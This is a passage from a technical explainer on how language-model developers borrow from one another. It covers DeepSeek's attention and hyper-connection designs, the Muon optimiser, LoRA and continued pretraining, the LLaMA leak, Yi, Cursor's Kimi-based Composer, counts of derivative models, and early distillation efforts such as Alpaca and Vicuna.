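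Moonshot adopted latent attention in Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model it released in July 2025. The Kimi K2 report describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's, but Moonshot's engineers checked the settings and changed some of them. Kimi K2 has 64 attention heads per layer, compared with 128 in DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot found that doubling the heads from 64 to 128 reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, while it raised the computation needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

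Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used DeepSeek's attention design in GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, and adjusted it for different hardware. According to *GLM-5* (2026), DeepSeek had chosen its number of attention heads to suit Nvidia's H800 processor. The GLM team cut the number by a third and made each head larger, which kept the amount of computation in training the same and reduced the amount needed to run the model.

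The GLM team also adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a small scoring network selects the most relevant earlier tokens and the model ignores the rest. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens to convert an existing model to sparse attention. The GLM team found that 20 billion were enough to match the original model's performance on long texts. Before choosing this design, the team tested several alternatives on a smaller model. The simplest, which limited half the layers to nearby tokens, lowered the score on one test of long texts from 75.28 to 44.93.

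Mistral, a French company, announced Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. It said it had trained the model from scratch but gave few details of the design. The released configuration specifies latent attention, and vLLM, a free program for running models, loads Mistral Large 3 by extending the code it uses for DeepSeek-V3. Mistral's main change to DeepSeek-V3's design was to use fewer, larger experts. Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets the settings needed to run them, so an open-weight release reveals most of the model's architecture even when the developer cites no earlier work.

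In DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, DeepSeek replaced latent attention with two newer methods that merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the September version needs 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the text, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed.

### How Muon updates the weights

Muon, like Adam, is an optimiser, a rule for changing a model's weights during training. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, released the code in October 2024 and explained it in a web post that December. He had developed it in an informal public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

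Adam treats every weight separately, but Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. Its basic update has three steps:

M ← μM + G

O ≈ UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

W ← W − ηO

G is the latest gradient for the matrix W, and M is a running total of past gradients (the momentum), with μ setting how fast old ones fade. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, by amounts given by the singular values in Σ. Muon replaces all of these values with roughly 1, a step called orthogonalisation, so that the weaker directions change the weights as much as the few strong ones that would otherwise dominate the update.

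Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. It first shrinks M so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each repetition turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 and then 0.99, after which it jumps back and forth between about 0.71 and 1.11. Jordan stopped after five repetitions because a rough answer was good enough.

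Researchers at Moonshot adapted Muon to large models in February 2025. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes the two problems they had to solve. First, the weights could grow too large for the 16-bit numbers used in training. Moonshot dealt with this through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Second, Muon works only on matrices, so Adam still had to handle the other parameters, with a separate learning rate to tune.

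For the learning rates, they multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(m, n), where m and n are the numbers of rows and columns in the matrix. The entries of an orthogonalised matrix have a typical size of 1/√max(m, n), so the multiplication brings that size to 0.2 for a matrix of any shape. Updates from AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model developers use, are about the same size, so a developer can keep the learning rate it had already tuned for AdamW.

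Moonshot tested the result on a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, and reported that Muon needed about half of AdamW's compute. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it then used Muon to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike (a sudden jump in prediction error). Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and *MONA* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the later models trained with it. The borrowing extends even to the constants. *MeqMuon* (2026) gives the multiplier as 0.2 for Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4.

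Other experiments mostly support Moonshot's estimate, at least when they measure the data or arithmetic needed. *Muon* (2025) tested the optimiser with latent attention and mixtures of experts, and found that it reached any given loss with 48% to 52% of AdamW's operations. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports more mixed results. Muon had the lower test error in all 20 comparisons on equal data, but AdamW finished ahead on language models when the researchers compared training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time. Badly chosen settings also hurt Muon more. These tests used small models, a single processor and a basic version of the code, and large developers have worked hard to reduce that overhead. A laboratory that downloaded the code without doing similar work might not have seen the saving.

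### When latent attention met Muon

Moonshot ran into a problem when it combined Muon with latent attention. In a medium-sized test with Muon, some attention scores grew past 1,000, which can make training unstable. The usual remedy is to normalise every query and key, but latent attention saves work by never rebuilding the full keys, so they can't be normalised. Moonshot instead invented QK-Clip, which scales down a head's query and key weights whenever that head's largest score passes 100.

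The GLM team had a different problem. With Muon, their models did worse with latent attention than with the older grouped-query attention. They traced this to the orthogonalisation step, which treated the weights of all the heads as one large matrix. In a change they call Muon Split, they cut the matrix into one piece per head and orthogonalised each piece separately. The last row below adds their change to the number and size of the heads:

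| Attention design | Reading | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| Latent | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| Latent, Muon Split | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| Latent, Muon Split, fewer and larger heads | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

The team concludes that Muon Split makes latent attention perform as well as grouped-query attention. This slightly overstates the result, since grouped-query attention still leads on three of the four tests, but Muon Split closed most of the gap. It also kept the attention scores stable without clipping.

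DeepSeek's engineers avoided the problem in V4 because their new attention design let them normalise queries and cached entries directly. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an American open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Its developers trained it with Muon and also avoided the problem, because they kept grouped-query attention and the usual remedy worked. Their model also shows that a developer can build a large open-weight model without latent attention.

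### The parts of DeepSeek-V4

The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites a source for nearly every component of the model. The table gives the main ones.

| Component | First published | DeepSeek's own? | What DeepSeek changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | No | Replaced the attention method and the residual connections |
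| Mixture of experts | MIT and Toronto, 1991; Google, 2017, for large language models | Partly | Uses many small experts and one shared by all tokens, its own 2024 design; V4 has a new scoring function |
| Balancing the load between experts | DeepSeek, 2024 | Yes | Added a slight penalty for imbalance within a text |
| Multi-token prediction | Microsoft, 2020; Meta, 2024 | Partly | Predicts the extra tokens in sequence, as in DeepSeek-V3; nothing new in V4 |
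| Compressed attention | DeepSeek, 2026 | Yes | New in V4; merges the cache entries of every 4 or every 128 tokens |
| Rotary embeddings | Zhuiyi, 2021 | No | Rotates only 64 numbers per head, and rotates the output back |
| RMSNorm | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | No | Also normalises queries and cached entries |
| SwiGLU | Google, 2020 | No | Caps extreme values, as OpenAI had done |
| Hyper-connections | ByteDance, 2024 | Partly | Constrained the mixing to keep training stable |
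| Muon | Jordan, 2024; Moonshot, 2025 | No | Made the orthogonalisation more exact |
| GRPO, for reinforcement learning | DeepSeek, 2024 | Yes | Kept settings close to those of its earlier models |
| On-policy distillation | Tsinghua and Microsoft, 2023; Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | No | Compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens |

In multi-token prediction, a small extra module learns to predict a token further ahead. When the model runs, the module can draft several tokens for the main network to check together, which is faster than generating them one by one. The GLM team also borrowed this method from DeepSeek-V3 and trained three such modules with shared weights. In their tests, the main network accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

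DeepSeek changed Muon to bring the singular values that jump between 0.71 and 1.11 close to 1. V4's optimiser runs eight iterations with Jordan's coefficients, then two with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5. The last two take a value of 1.11 to 1.01 and then to 1.00.

At the end of training, DeepSeek used on-policy distillation, a method that came from outside the company. It first trained more than ten specialist models of its own in fields such as mathematics and coding. The final model then wrote its own answers, and at each token DeepSeek adjusted it to bring its probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. Earlier developers usually estimated the difference in probabilities from only the token that the model being trained had chosen, which takes little computation but gives a noisy estimate. DeepSeek compared the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which contains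 more than 100,000.

The table also shows two rivals borrowing from each other. Moonshot took latent attention and much of the rest of its architecture from DeepSeek in 2025, and DeepSeek took Moonshot's version of Muon in 2026.

### Why a citation does not measure value

A citation can show that developers used a method, but not how much worse the model would have been without it. The table gives RMSNorm and compressed attention one row each. Yet DeepSeek could probably have replaced RMSNorm with layer normalisation with little loss, whereas it says compressed attention is what makes texts of a million tokens practical.

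Comparing a finished model with its predecessor doesn't show how much each change contributed either. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 base model beats DeepSeek-V3.2's base model on most of the company's tests, with 13 billion active parameters against 37 billion. But DeepSeek changed the attention, residual connections, optimiser and training data between the two, and it credits the architecture, data and training improvements together.

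The standard way to separate such effects is an ablation, like those OpenAI ran on the first GPT. But the result depends on the rest of the model. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that latent attention did better than standard attention in models trained with AdamW. The GLM team, training with Muon, found that it did worse than grouped-query attention until they changed the optimiser. The two results don't contradict each other, since the baselines also differ, but neither shows how well latent attention would do in every model.

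Developers also keep using components out of habit or convenience. SwiGLU has been in nearly every well-known open-weight model since LLaMA, yet DeepSeek's engineers propose replacing it with something simpler because its exponentials and divisions slow the hardware. They removed other parts of V4 within five months. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps only one of V4's two kinds of compressed attention, in a revised form, and its developers left multi-token prediction out of the main pretraining run.

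Citations miss some borrowing too. Sirovatka and colleagues scale the first layer of their network by a factor they found in a paper. They note that it also appears in the configuration files of xAI's Grok models and in the code for Google's early Gemma models. A developer who copied it from those files would have had no paper to cite.

### Repairing hyper-connections

Hyper-connections show how much work can remain after publication. An ordinary residual network passes a single running signal, x + F(x), from layer to layer. In 2024, researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, proposed carrying several signals side by side and letting the network learn how to mix them:

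X_next = B X + C F(A X)

X holds the parallel signals, of which DeepSeek-V4 has four. A combines them into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the signals with one another. The layer stays the same size, so this adds little arithmetic. ByteDance's researchers found that models with hyper-connections learned better than models with ordinary residual connections.

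Training often became unstable when DeepSeek's engineers stacked many such layers, because each layer multiplies the signal by its own learned matrix B, whereas an ordinary residual connection passes x on unchanged. If each matrix enlarged the signal by 5%, it would be about 20 times larger after the 61 layers of the bigger DeepSeek-V4 model. In a test model with 27 billion parameters, DeepSeek measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times, and the model's error jumped partway through training.

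*mHC* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the problem, addresses it by allowing only matrices whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Each new signal is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify them. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so repeated mixing cannot amplify the signals either, at any depth.

To get a matrix of this kind, the program uses a procedure that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp published in 1967. It first makes all the entries positive, then repeatedly divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1) approaches one with rows (0.634, 0.366) and (0.366, 0.634). DeepSeek-V4 repeats the two divisions 20 times.

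The mathematics fits on a page, but carrying four signals instead of one takes more memory and more communication between processors. DeepSeek's engineers wrote GPU programs that combine several operations into one, recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, and rearranged the training schedule so that communication overlapped with computation. With these changes, hyper-connections added 6.7% to the time of a training stage. A laboratory that had only ByteDance's paper would have had to find the instability, explain it and do this engineering itself.

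Other researchers soon began working on the repair DeepSeek had published. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) criticises the constraint for limiting what the network can express and proposes a different one. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) addresses the computation needed to produce the constrained matrices. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes training the parallel signals for different purposes. DeepSeek itself revised the design again for V4.1.

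### Getting a borrowed design to train

Even with the repair, DeepSeek-V4's training suffered repeated loss spikes, which came back even after the engineers returned to an earlier saved version. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the choice of experts seemed to make these worse. They used two fixes. The first chose the experts for each batch with slightly older weights. This slowed training by about 20% while it was on, so they had it switch on only after a spike. The second capped the values inside SwiGLU, as OpenAI had done. DeepSeek's engineers say they do not fully understand why either fix works.

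Adopting Muon also took engineering work. Large developers usually split each weight matrix across many processors, which suits AdamW because it updates every weight separately. Muon needs the whole matrix in one place, so DeepSeek had to write a new scheme for distributing matrices that gave every processor a similar amount of work.

Smaller developers have less time for such problems. Sirovatka and colleagues took their expert design from DeepSeek and their optimiser from Jordan, and used a published training program. They also borrowed a published rule for splitting long numbers into tokens, but it took minutes on some documents, so they rewrote it. They tried SuperBPE, a published method that lets a token span several words. Their version needed about 29% fewer tokens for English text, but it did not improve their test models, and they dropped it.

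The first few attempts to train the largest model failed. The model began sending too many tokens to some experts, others stopped being useful, and the error stopped falling. Lowering the learning rate and making two other small changes only delayed the problem. With little time left on its 2,048 GPUs, the team made six changes at once, including a new balancing method of its own, an extra balancing penalty from DeepSeek's reports, and more layers without experts. The next run trained on 17 trillion tokens without a spike in the error, but the team had no time to test which changes had fixed the problem.

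## What does starting from another developer's weights save?

The American model Trinity took most of its design from published work, but the first few attempts at its largest training run still failed. A developer that starts from another developer's finished weights avoids that risk, because the other developer has already paid for both the failed runs and the successful one. However, it must accept the model size, structure and training data that the other developer chose.

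### Finetuning, adapters and continued pretraining

In full finetuning, the developer resumes training on new examples, such as questions with good answers, and lets every weight change. A few thousand examples can be enough to change a model's tone, the format of its answers or its skill at a narrow task, but they are a poor way to teach it many new facts. Training a model too heavily on new examples also makes it lose some of its earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

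Full finetuning takes a lot of memory. In a common setup with Adam, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, not counting the memory used to process text, and doesn't fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in 2021. They froze the original weights and trained only a small correction, called an adapter:

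W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is one of the base model's matrices, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed number that scales the correction. The rank, r, is small, often 8 or 16. An attention matrix in the smallest LLaMA model has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many. A developer who adapts two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers trains 4.2 million numbers, which fit in a file of about 8 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the full model.

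LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. The computer still has to run the whole model forwards and propagate the error back through its layers. It skips only computing the gradients of the frozen weights, which takes about a third of the usual 6ND operations.

The small rank r also limits what an adapter can do, because the adapter can change a layer's output in at most r independent directions. This is often enough for a new style or a narrow task. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on code and mathematics and found that LoRA, at its usual settings, learned less than full finetuning but also forgot less. Reproducing full finetuning's changes to the matrices would take a rank 10 to 100 times higher.

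Continued pretraining trains the model further on predicting the next token, usually with billions of tokens of new text. That is enough data to teach a model another language or a specialised field, or to extend the length of text it can handle. A developer can even change part of the architecture, as Zhipu's GLM team did when it converted a model to sparse attention with 20 billion tokens of extra training. With larger changes, most of the old weights can't be reused, as the developer of Solar Open 2 found.

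None of these methods gives the developer the base model's training data. If the base model was trained on pirated books or the output of a rival's model, those texts helped shape the weights that other developers build on, and those developers may never find out.

### Ten thousand times less computation

Suppose a developer wants a model with 7 billion parameters. Pretraining it on 1 trillion tokens takes

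6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations

Full finetuning of an existing model of the same size on 100 million tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

which is ten thousand times less. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 29,000 hours for the pretraining and just under three hours for the finetuning. At $2 an hour, that is $58,000 against $6.

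The ratio is correct for a developer who wants the base model with slightly different behaviour. A more ambitious developer has to add far more training, and the saving shrinks quickly:

saving factor = (base compute + added compute) / added compute

If the developer continues pretraining on 200 billion tokens, the factor falls from about 10,000 to 6. Reinforcement learning reduces it further because the model must generate many long attempts at each problem. The developer also spends about as much on collecting good examples, testing the result and paying staff, no matter who trained the base model. In this example, the entire pretraining run costs less than an engineer's yearly salary.

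The calculation also understates the savings in one respect, because the 6ND rule leaves out the base developer's exploratory runs. Avoiding those runs matters most to a company that has never pretrained a large model.

The saving can also tie a company to one family of models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of the market, describes a company that learns a model's particular strengths and failures by adapting it. This knowledge makes the next model from the same family cheaper to adapt, but some of it is useless for a rival family.

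### How LLaMA got out

On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA for researchers, who could apply for the weights under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The model came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but the files soon spread widely online.

Hobbyists and university groups that could not have afforded to train LLaMA were soon building on its weights. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. It stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which reduced the model from 13 gigabytes to about 4. The same month, university groups finetuned LLaMA on text from OpenAI's models to make the chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna.

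Chinese developers also built on LLaMA, although it was bad at Chinese. Its vocabulary included fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, so each of the others took several tokens. In April 2023 Yiming Cui, Ziqing Yang and Xin Yao described a version with a vocabulary of 49,953 tokens instead of 32,000, which cut one 28-character sentence from 35 tokens to 16. They trained the representations of the new tokens, along with LoRA adapters for the rest of the network, on about 20 gigabytes of Chinese text. Meta's licence did not let them distribute LLaMA itself, so they published only their additions, which users had to combine with a copy of the original.

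The leak probably mattered most to hobbyists, because Meta offered access only to people at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industry research laboratories. It probably brought their work forward by a few months at most, since Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

### Yi used Llama's design with new weights

In November 2023, the Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, a model that did very well on public leaderboards. Within days Eric Hartford, an American developer who finetuned open models, pointed out on its Hugging Face page that the architecture was the same as Llama's except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors (the arrays that hold the weights). He asked the company to restore the original names, partly so that software written for Llama could load the model without changes.

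Many people saw the renaming as an attempt to hide where the model came from. 01.AI replied that its engineers had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and neglected to change them back. It restored the names and credited Llama. Lee later told the *New York Times* that most AI companies built on open technology in this way, and that his company had trained its model from scratch with its own data and algorithms.

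The published settings support him. Yi-34B's layers are 7,168 numbers wide and its vocabulary has 64,000 tokens, compared with 6,656 and 32,000 for the closest LLaMA model, so Meta's matrices would not have fitted. 01.AI reported training on 3.1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took 6.3 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than Meta had used for its largest LLaMA.

Using Llama's architecture for Yi saved 01.AI the work of choosing and testing one, but it saved nothing on the final training run because the company trained its own weights. Once 01.AI had restored Llama's tensor names, users could also run Yi with tools written for Llama. The company should have credited Meta from the start, but calling Yi a copy of Llama wrongly implies that it reused the weights too.

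### Cursor's Composer

In March 2026, the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its coding assistant that started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not disclose this at first. According to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a debugging server. One of the program's requests contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl".

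Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi model. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, admitted that the company should have mentioned Kimi in its announcement. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it was using Kimi through Fireworks, a hosting firm, under an authorised commercial partnership. Rush later named Kimi K2.5 and thanked its developers in *A technical report on Composer 2*, which introduced Cursor's paper on Composer 2.

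That paper, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), explains what Cursor did with the weights. Cursor's researchers compared possible base models on knowledge of code, ability to track a program's state and how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and also considered how efficiently each would run. They continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a mixture of mostly code and added new layers for multi-token prediction, which they had to train from scratch. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close imitation of the Cursor product, updating all the model's parameters.

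To check whether the continued pretraining was worthwhile, they gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after the reinforcement learning.

It is harder to tell how much of Composer's ability came from Kimi. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach in several tries. Cursor found that Composer's average score and its best score from several attempts both rose throughout training. This suggests that Composer learned to solve problems Kimi rarely solved, though Kimi might have solved them too with more attempts.

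Public tests give a mixed picture. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks at a computer's command line, and SWE-bench Multilingual of repairs to real software in several programming languages. The scores are the developers' own, in per cent:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 69.3 | 79.8 |

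Composer 2 scored well above its base model on the first test and about the same on the second. The two companies ran the tests with different software around the model, so the small gap on the second test is not meaningful and the larger gap on the first is only a rough guide.

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi weights. Cursor says on its *Composer* product page that its own additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85% of the model's compute. If that is right, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot had, up from about three times for Composer 2. Part of the added training again used published methods. For continued pretraining, Cursor switched from AdamW to Muon and orthogonalised the update for each attention head separately, much as the GLM team had.

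Moonshot's share still took a lot of computation. It trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then K2.5 on about 15 trillion more, with 32 billion active parameters. By the 6ND rule, that took 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as training the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model.

Kimi contributed more to Composer 2.5 than its share of the compute implies. Taken at face value, the compute shares imply that Cursor would have needed only 18% more compute to train the model entirely by itself (15 divided by 85). But they don't measure how much each stage added to the model's ability, because an operation spent generating a practice attempt may teach a model more or less than one spent on pretraining. Cursor would also have needed trillions of tokens of general text, people who knew how to pretrain a trillion-parameter model and several more months before it could begin the reinforcement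 learning it was good at.

Cursor then moved towards training its own base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, in July. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that Cursor had become Grok Build by the end of November. In the meantime, Kimi's weights had let Cursor sell a competitive model of its own.

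### Counting derivatives

Anyone who uploads a derivative model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent model. Most counts of derivatives rely on these tags, but the counts differ in what they include.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 language models, leaving out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. By their count, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Figures for single months can mislead, and Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through their filter. They describe Qwen's share since May 2025 more cautiously, as 40% or more and growing slowly.

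Other counts include all derivatives to date. Hugging Face (2026) gave two figures for Qwen in its spring report, one of which included every model tagged Qwen. In its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, it counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives.

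| Source | Figure for Qwen | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | 69% | New derivatives in February 2026, after filtering |
| Hugging Face, spring | Over 113,000 | Derivatives on the site |
| Hugging Face, spring | Over 200,000 | All models with a Qwen tag |
| Hugging Face, summer | 151,448 | Derivatives on the site |
| Alibaba | Over 300,000 | Derivatives in its "ecosystem" |

The totals differ by more than a factor of two, so a count of derivatives is hard to interpret without knowing how they were counted. Qwen is still clearly the most common starting point for models that people publish on Hugging Face.

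In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the tags to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. They linked each model to its recorded parent, which its developer had finetuned, added an adapter to, merged with another model or compressed. The tree for one of IBM's Granite models has 147 members over five generations. IBM's original has 18 children, 13 of which are compressed copies, and only two of the 18 have children of their own. Most trees are similarly shallow, but a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

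The trees also show that information gets lost, as a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. In 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs with recorded licences, the child's licence differed from the parent's, and the changes tended to be from restrictive to permissive terms. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes may violate the parent's licence. Their method can only find relationships that developers recorded, and it treats different sizes of the same model as separate families, even when one company trained them together.

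A count of derivatives gives a student's weekend adapter the same weight as a product with a million users. It also favours small models, which people can finetune on a single GPU. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of downloads. DeepSeek's models are mostly much too large to finetune on one GPU and have relatively few derivatives. Yet in January 2026 they handled 31% of the text that went through the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

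Counts of derivative models often leave out commercial ones. Cursor, which VentureBeat reported was worth $29.3 billion, never published the weights of Composer, its Kimi derivative, so Composer is not included in Kimi's count. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* similarly notes that Kimi's measured adoption was small at the start of 2026, even though American start-ups were building on large Chinese models.

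The family trees also leave out scientific influence, unless it comes with weights. Yi uses Llama's design and Kimi K2 uses DeepSeek-V3's, but the trees count neither as a derivative because their developers trained new weights.

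## What can a model gain from another model's answers?

Cursor could build on Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot had published the weights. Nobody outside Anthropic can build on Claude in that way, but customers can ask Claude questions, and a developer can train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. US government agencies call distillation the core of how Chinese companies develop their models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones. Experiments since 2015 have shown that distillation can work very well, though the gain varies greatly with the model being trained, the model supplying the answers and the task.

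### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a network is given only the right answer for each example. A trained network's output contains more information because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network assigns a very low probability to "garbage truck", but one still many times higher than the probability it assigns to "carrot". A student model trained to reproduce these probabilities also learns which things resemble each other.

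Such small numbers have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and his co-authors enlarged them with a temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for answer i. Suppose a teacher network, given a handwritten 2, assigns scores of 10, 3 and 1 to the digits 2, 3 and 7. At the usual temperature of 1, their probabilities are 99.90%, 0.09% and 0.01%. At a temperature of 5, they are 71%, 17% and 12%, and the student can easily learn that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

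The student then trains on a weighted average of two errors:

loss = (1 − λ) × T² × H(p, q_T) + λ × H(y, q₁)

H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ

The first term compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's, q_T, both at temperature T. The second compares the correct label y with the student's probabilities at the usual temperature. H(a, b) is the cross-entropy, which for a given a is lowest when b equals a. The weight λ on the correct labels is usually small. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's gradients by a factor of roughly T², so multiplying by T² keeps the two terms in balance.

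Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test pictures and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training pictures. It still recognised most of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

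In a language model, every next token is a choice of this kind. A developer that has the teacher's weights can read all the probabilities, as DeepSeek did when it merged its own specialist models into V4. The two models normally need the same vocabulary, because each probability belongs to a particular token. Newer methods can match models with different vocabularies.

### Training on written answers

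A closed service generally returns only text. The student trains on that text in the same way as on text by people, with the usual loss for predicting the next token:

loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and q is the probability the student gave it. The student trains only on the token the teacher chose, not on the probabilities the teacher gave the alternatives. A developer could estimate those probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but that would be very expensive. The method is simple, though, because the developer doesn't need to know anything about the teacher's design, and the two models can differ in size and vocabulary.

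Some researchers call training on another model's written answers "imitation" and use "distillation" only for training a model to match another's probabilities. In the public debate of 2026, "distillation" nearly always means training on written answers.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

The first well-known attempts came within weeks of LLaMA's release. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They showed samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it write more until they had 52,000. Generating this data cost less than $500, and finetuning the smallest LLaMA model on it took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

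Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The authors were surprised, and warned that their test was small and not very varied. They noticed that Alpaca often made things up, even more than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the capital had changed decades earlier.

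LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed two weeks later. The team finetuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for around $300 on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so it didn't need to query OpenAI for training data. The team then had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points in total and ChatGPT scored 693, which put Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's score. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics or code.

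These prices left out the cost of developing the teacher and of pretraining LLaMA. According to LMSYS, Meta spent 82,000 GPU-hours on the smallest LLaMA, compared with 24 for finetuning Alpaca. Still, people in the industry began to ask whether closed models could keep any advantage if a rival could copy one for a few hundred dollars.

### The students copied style more than knowledge

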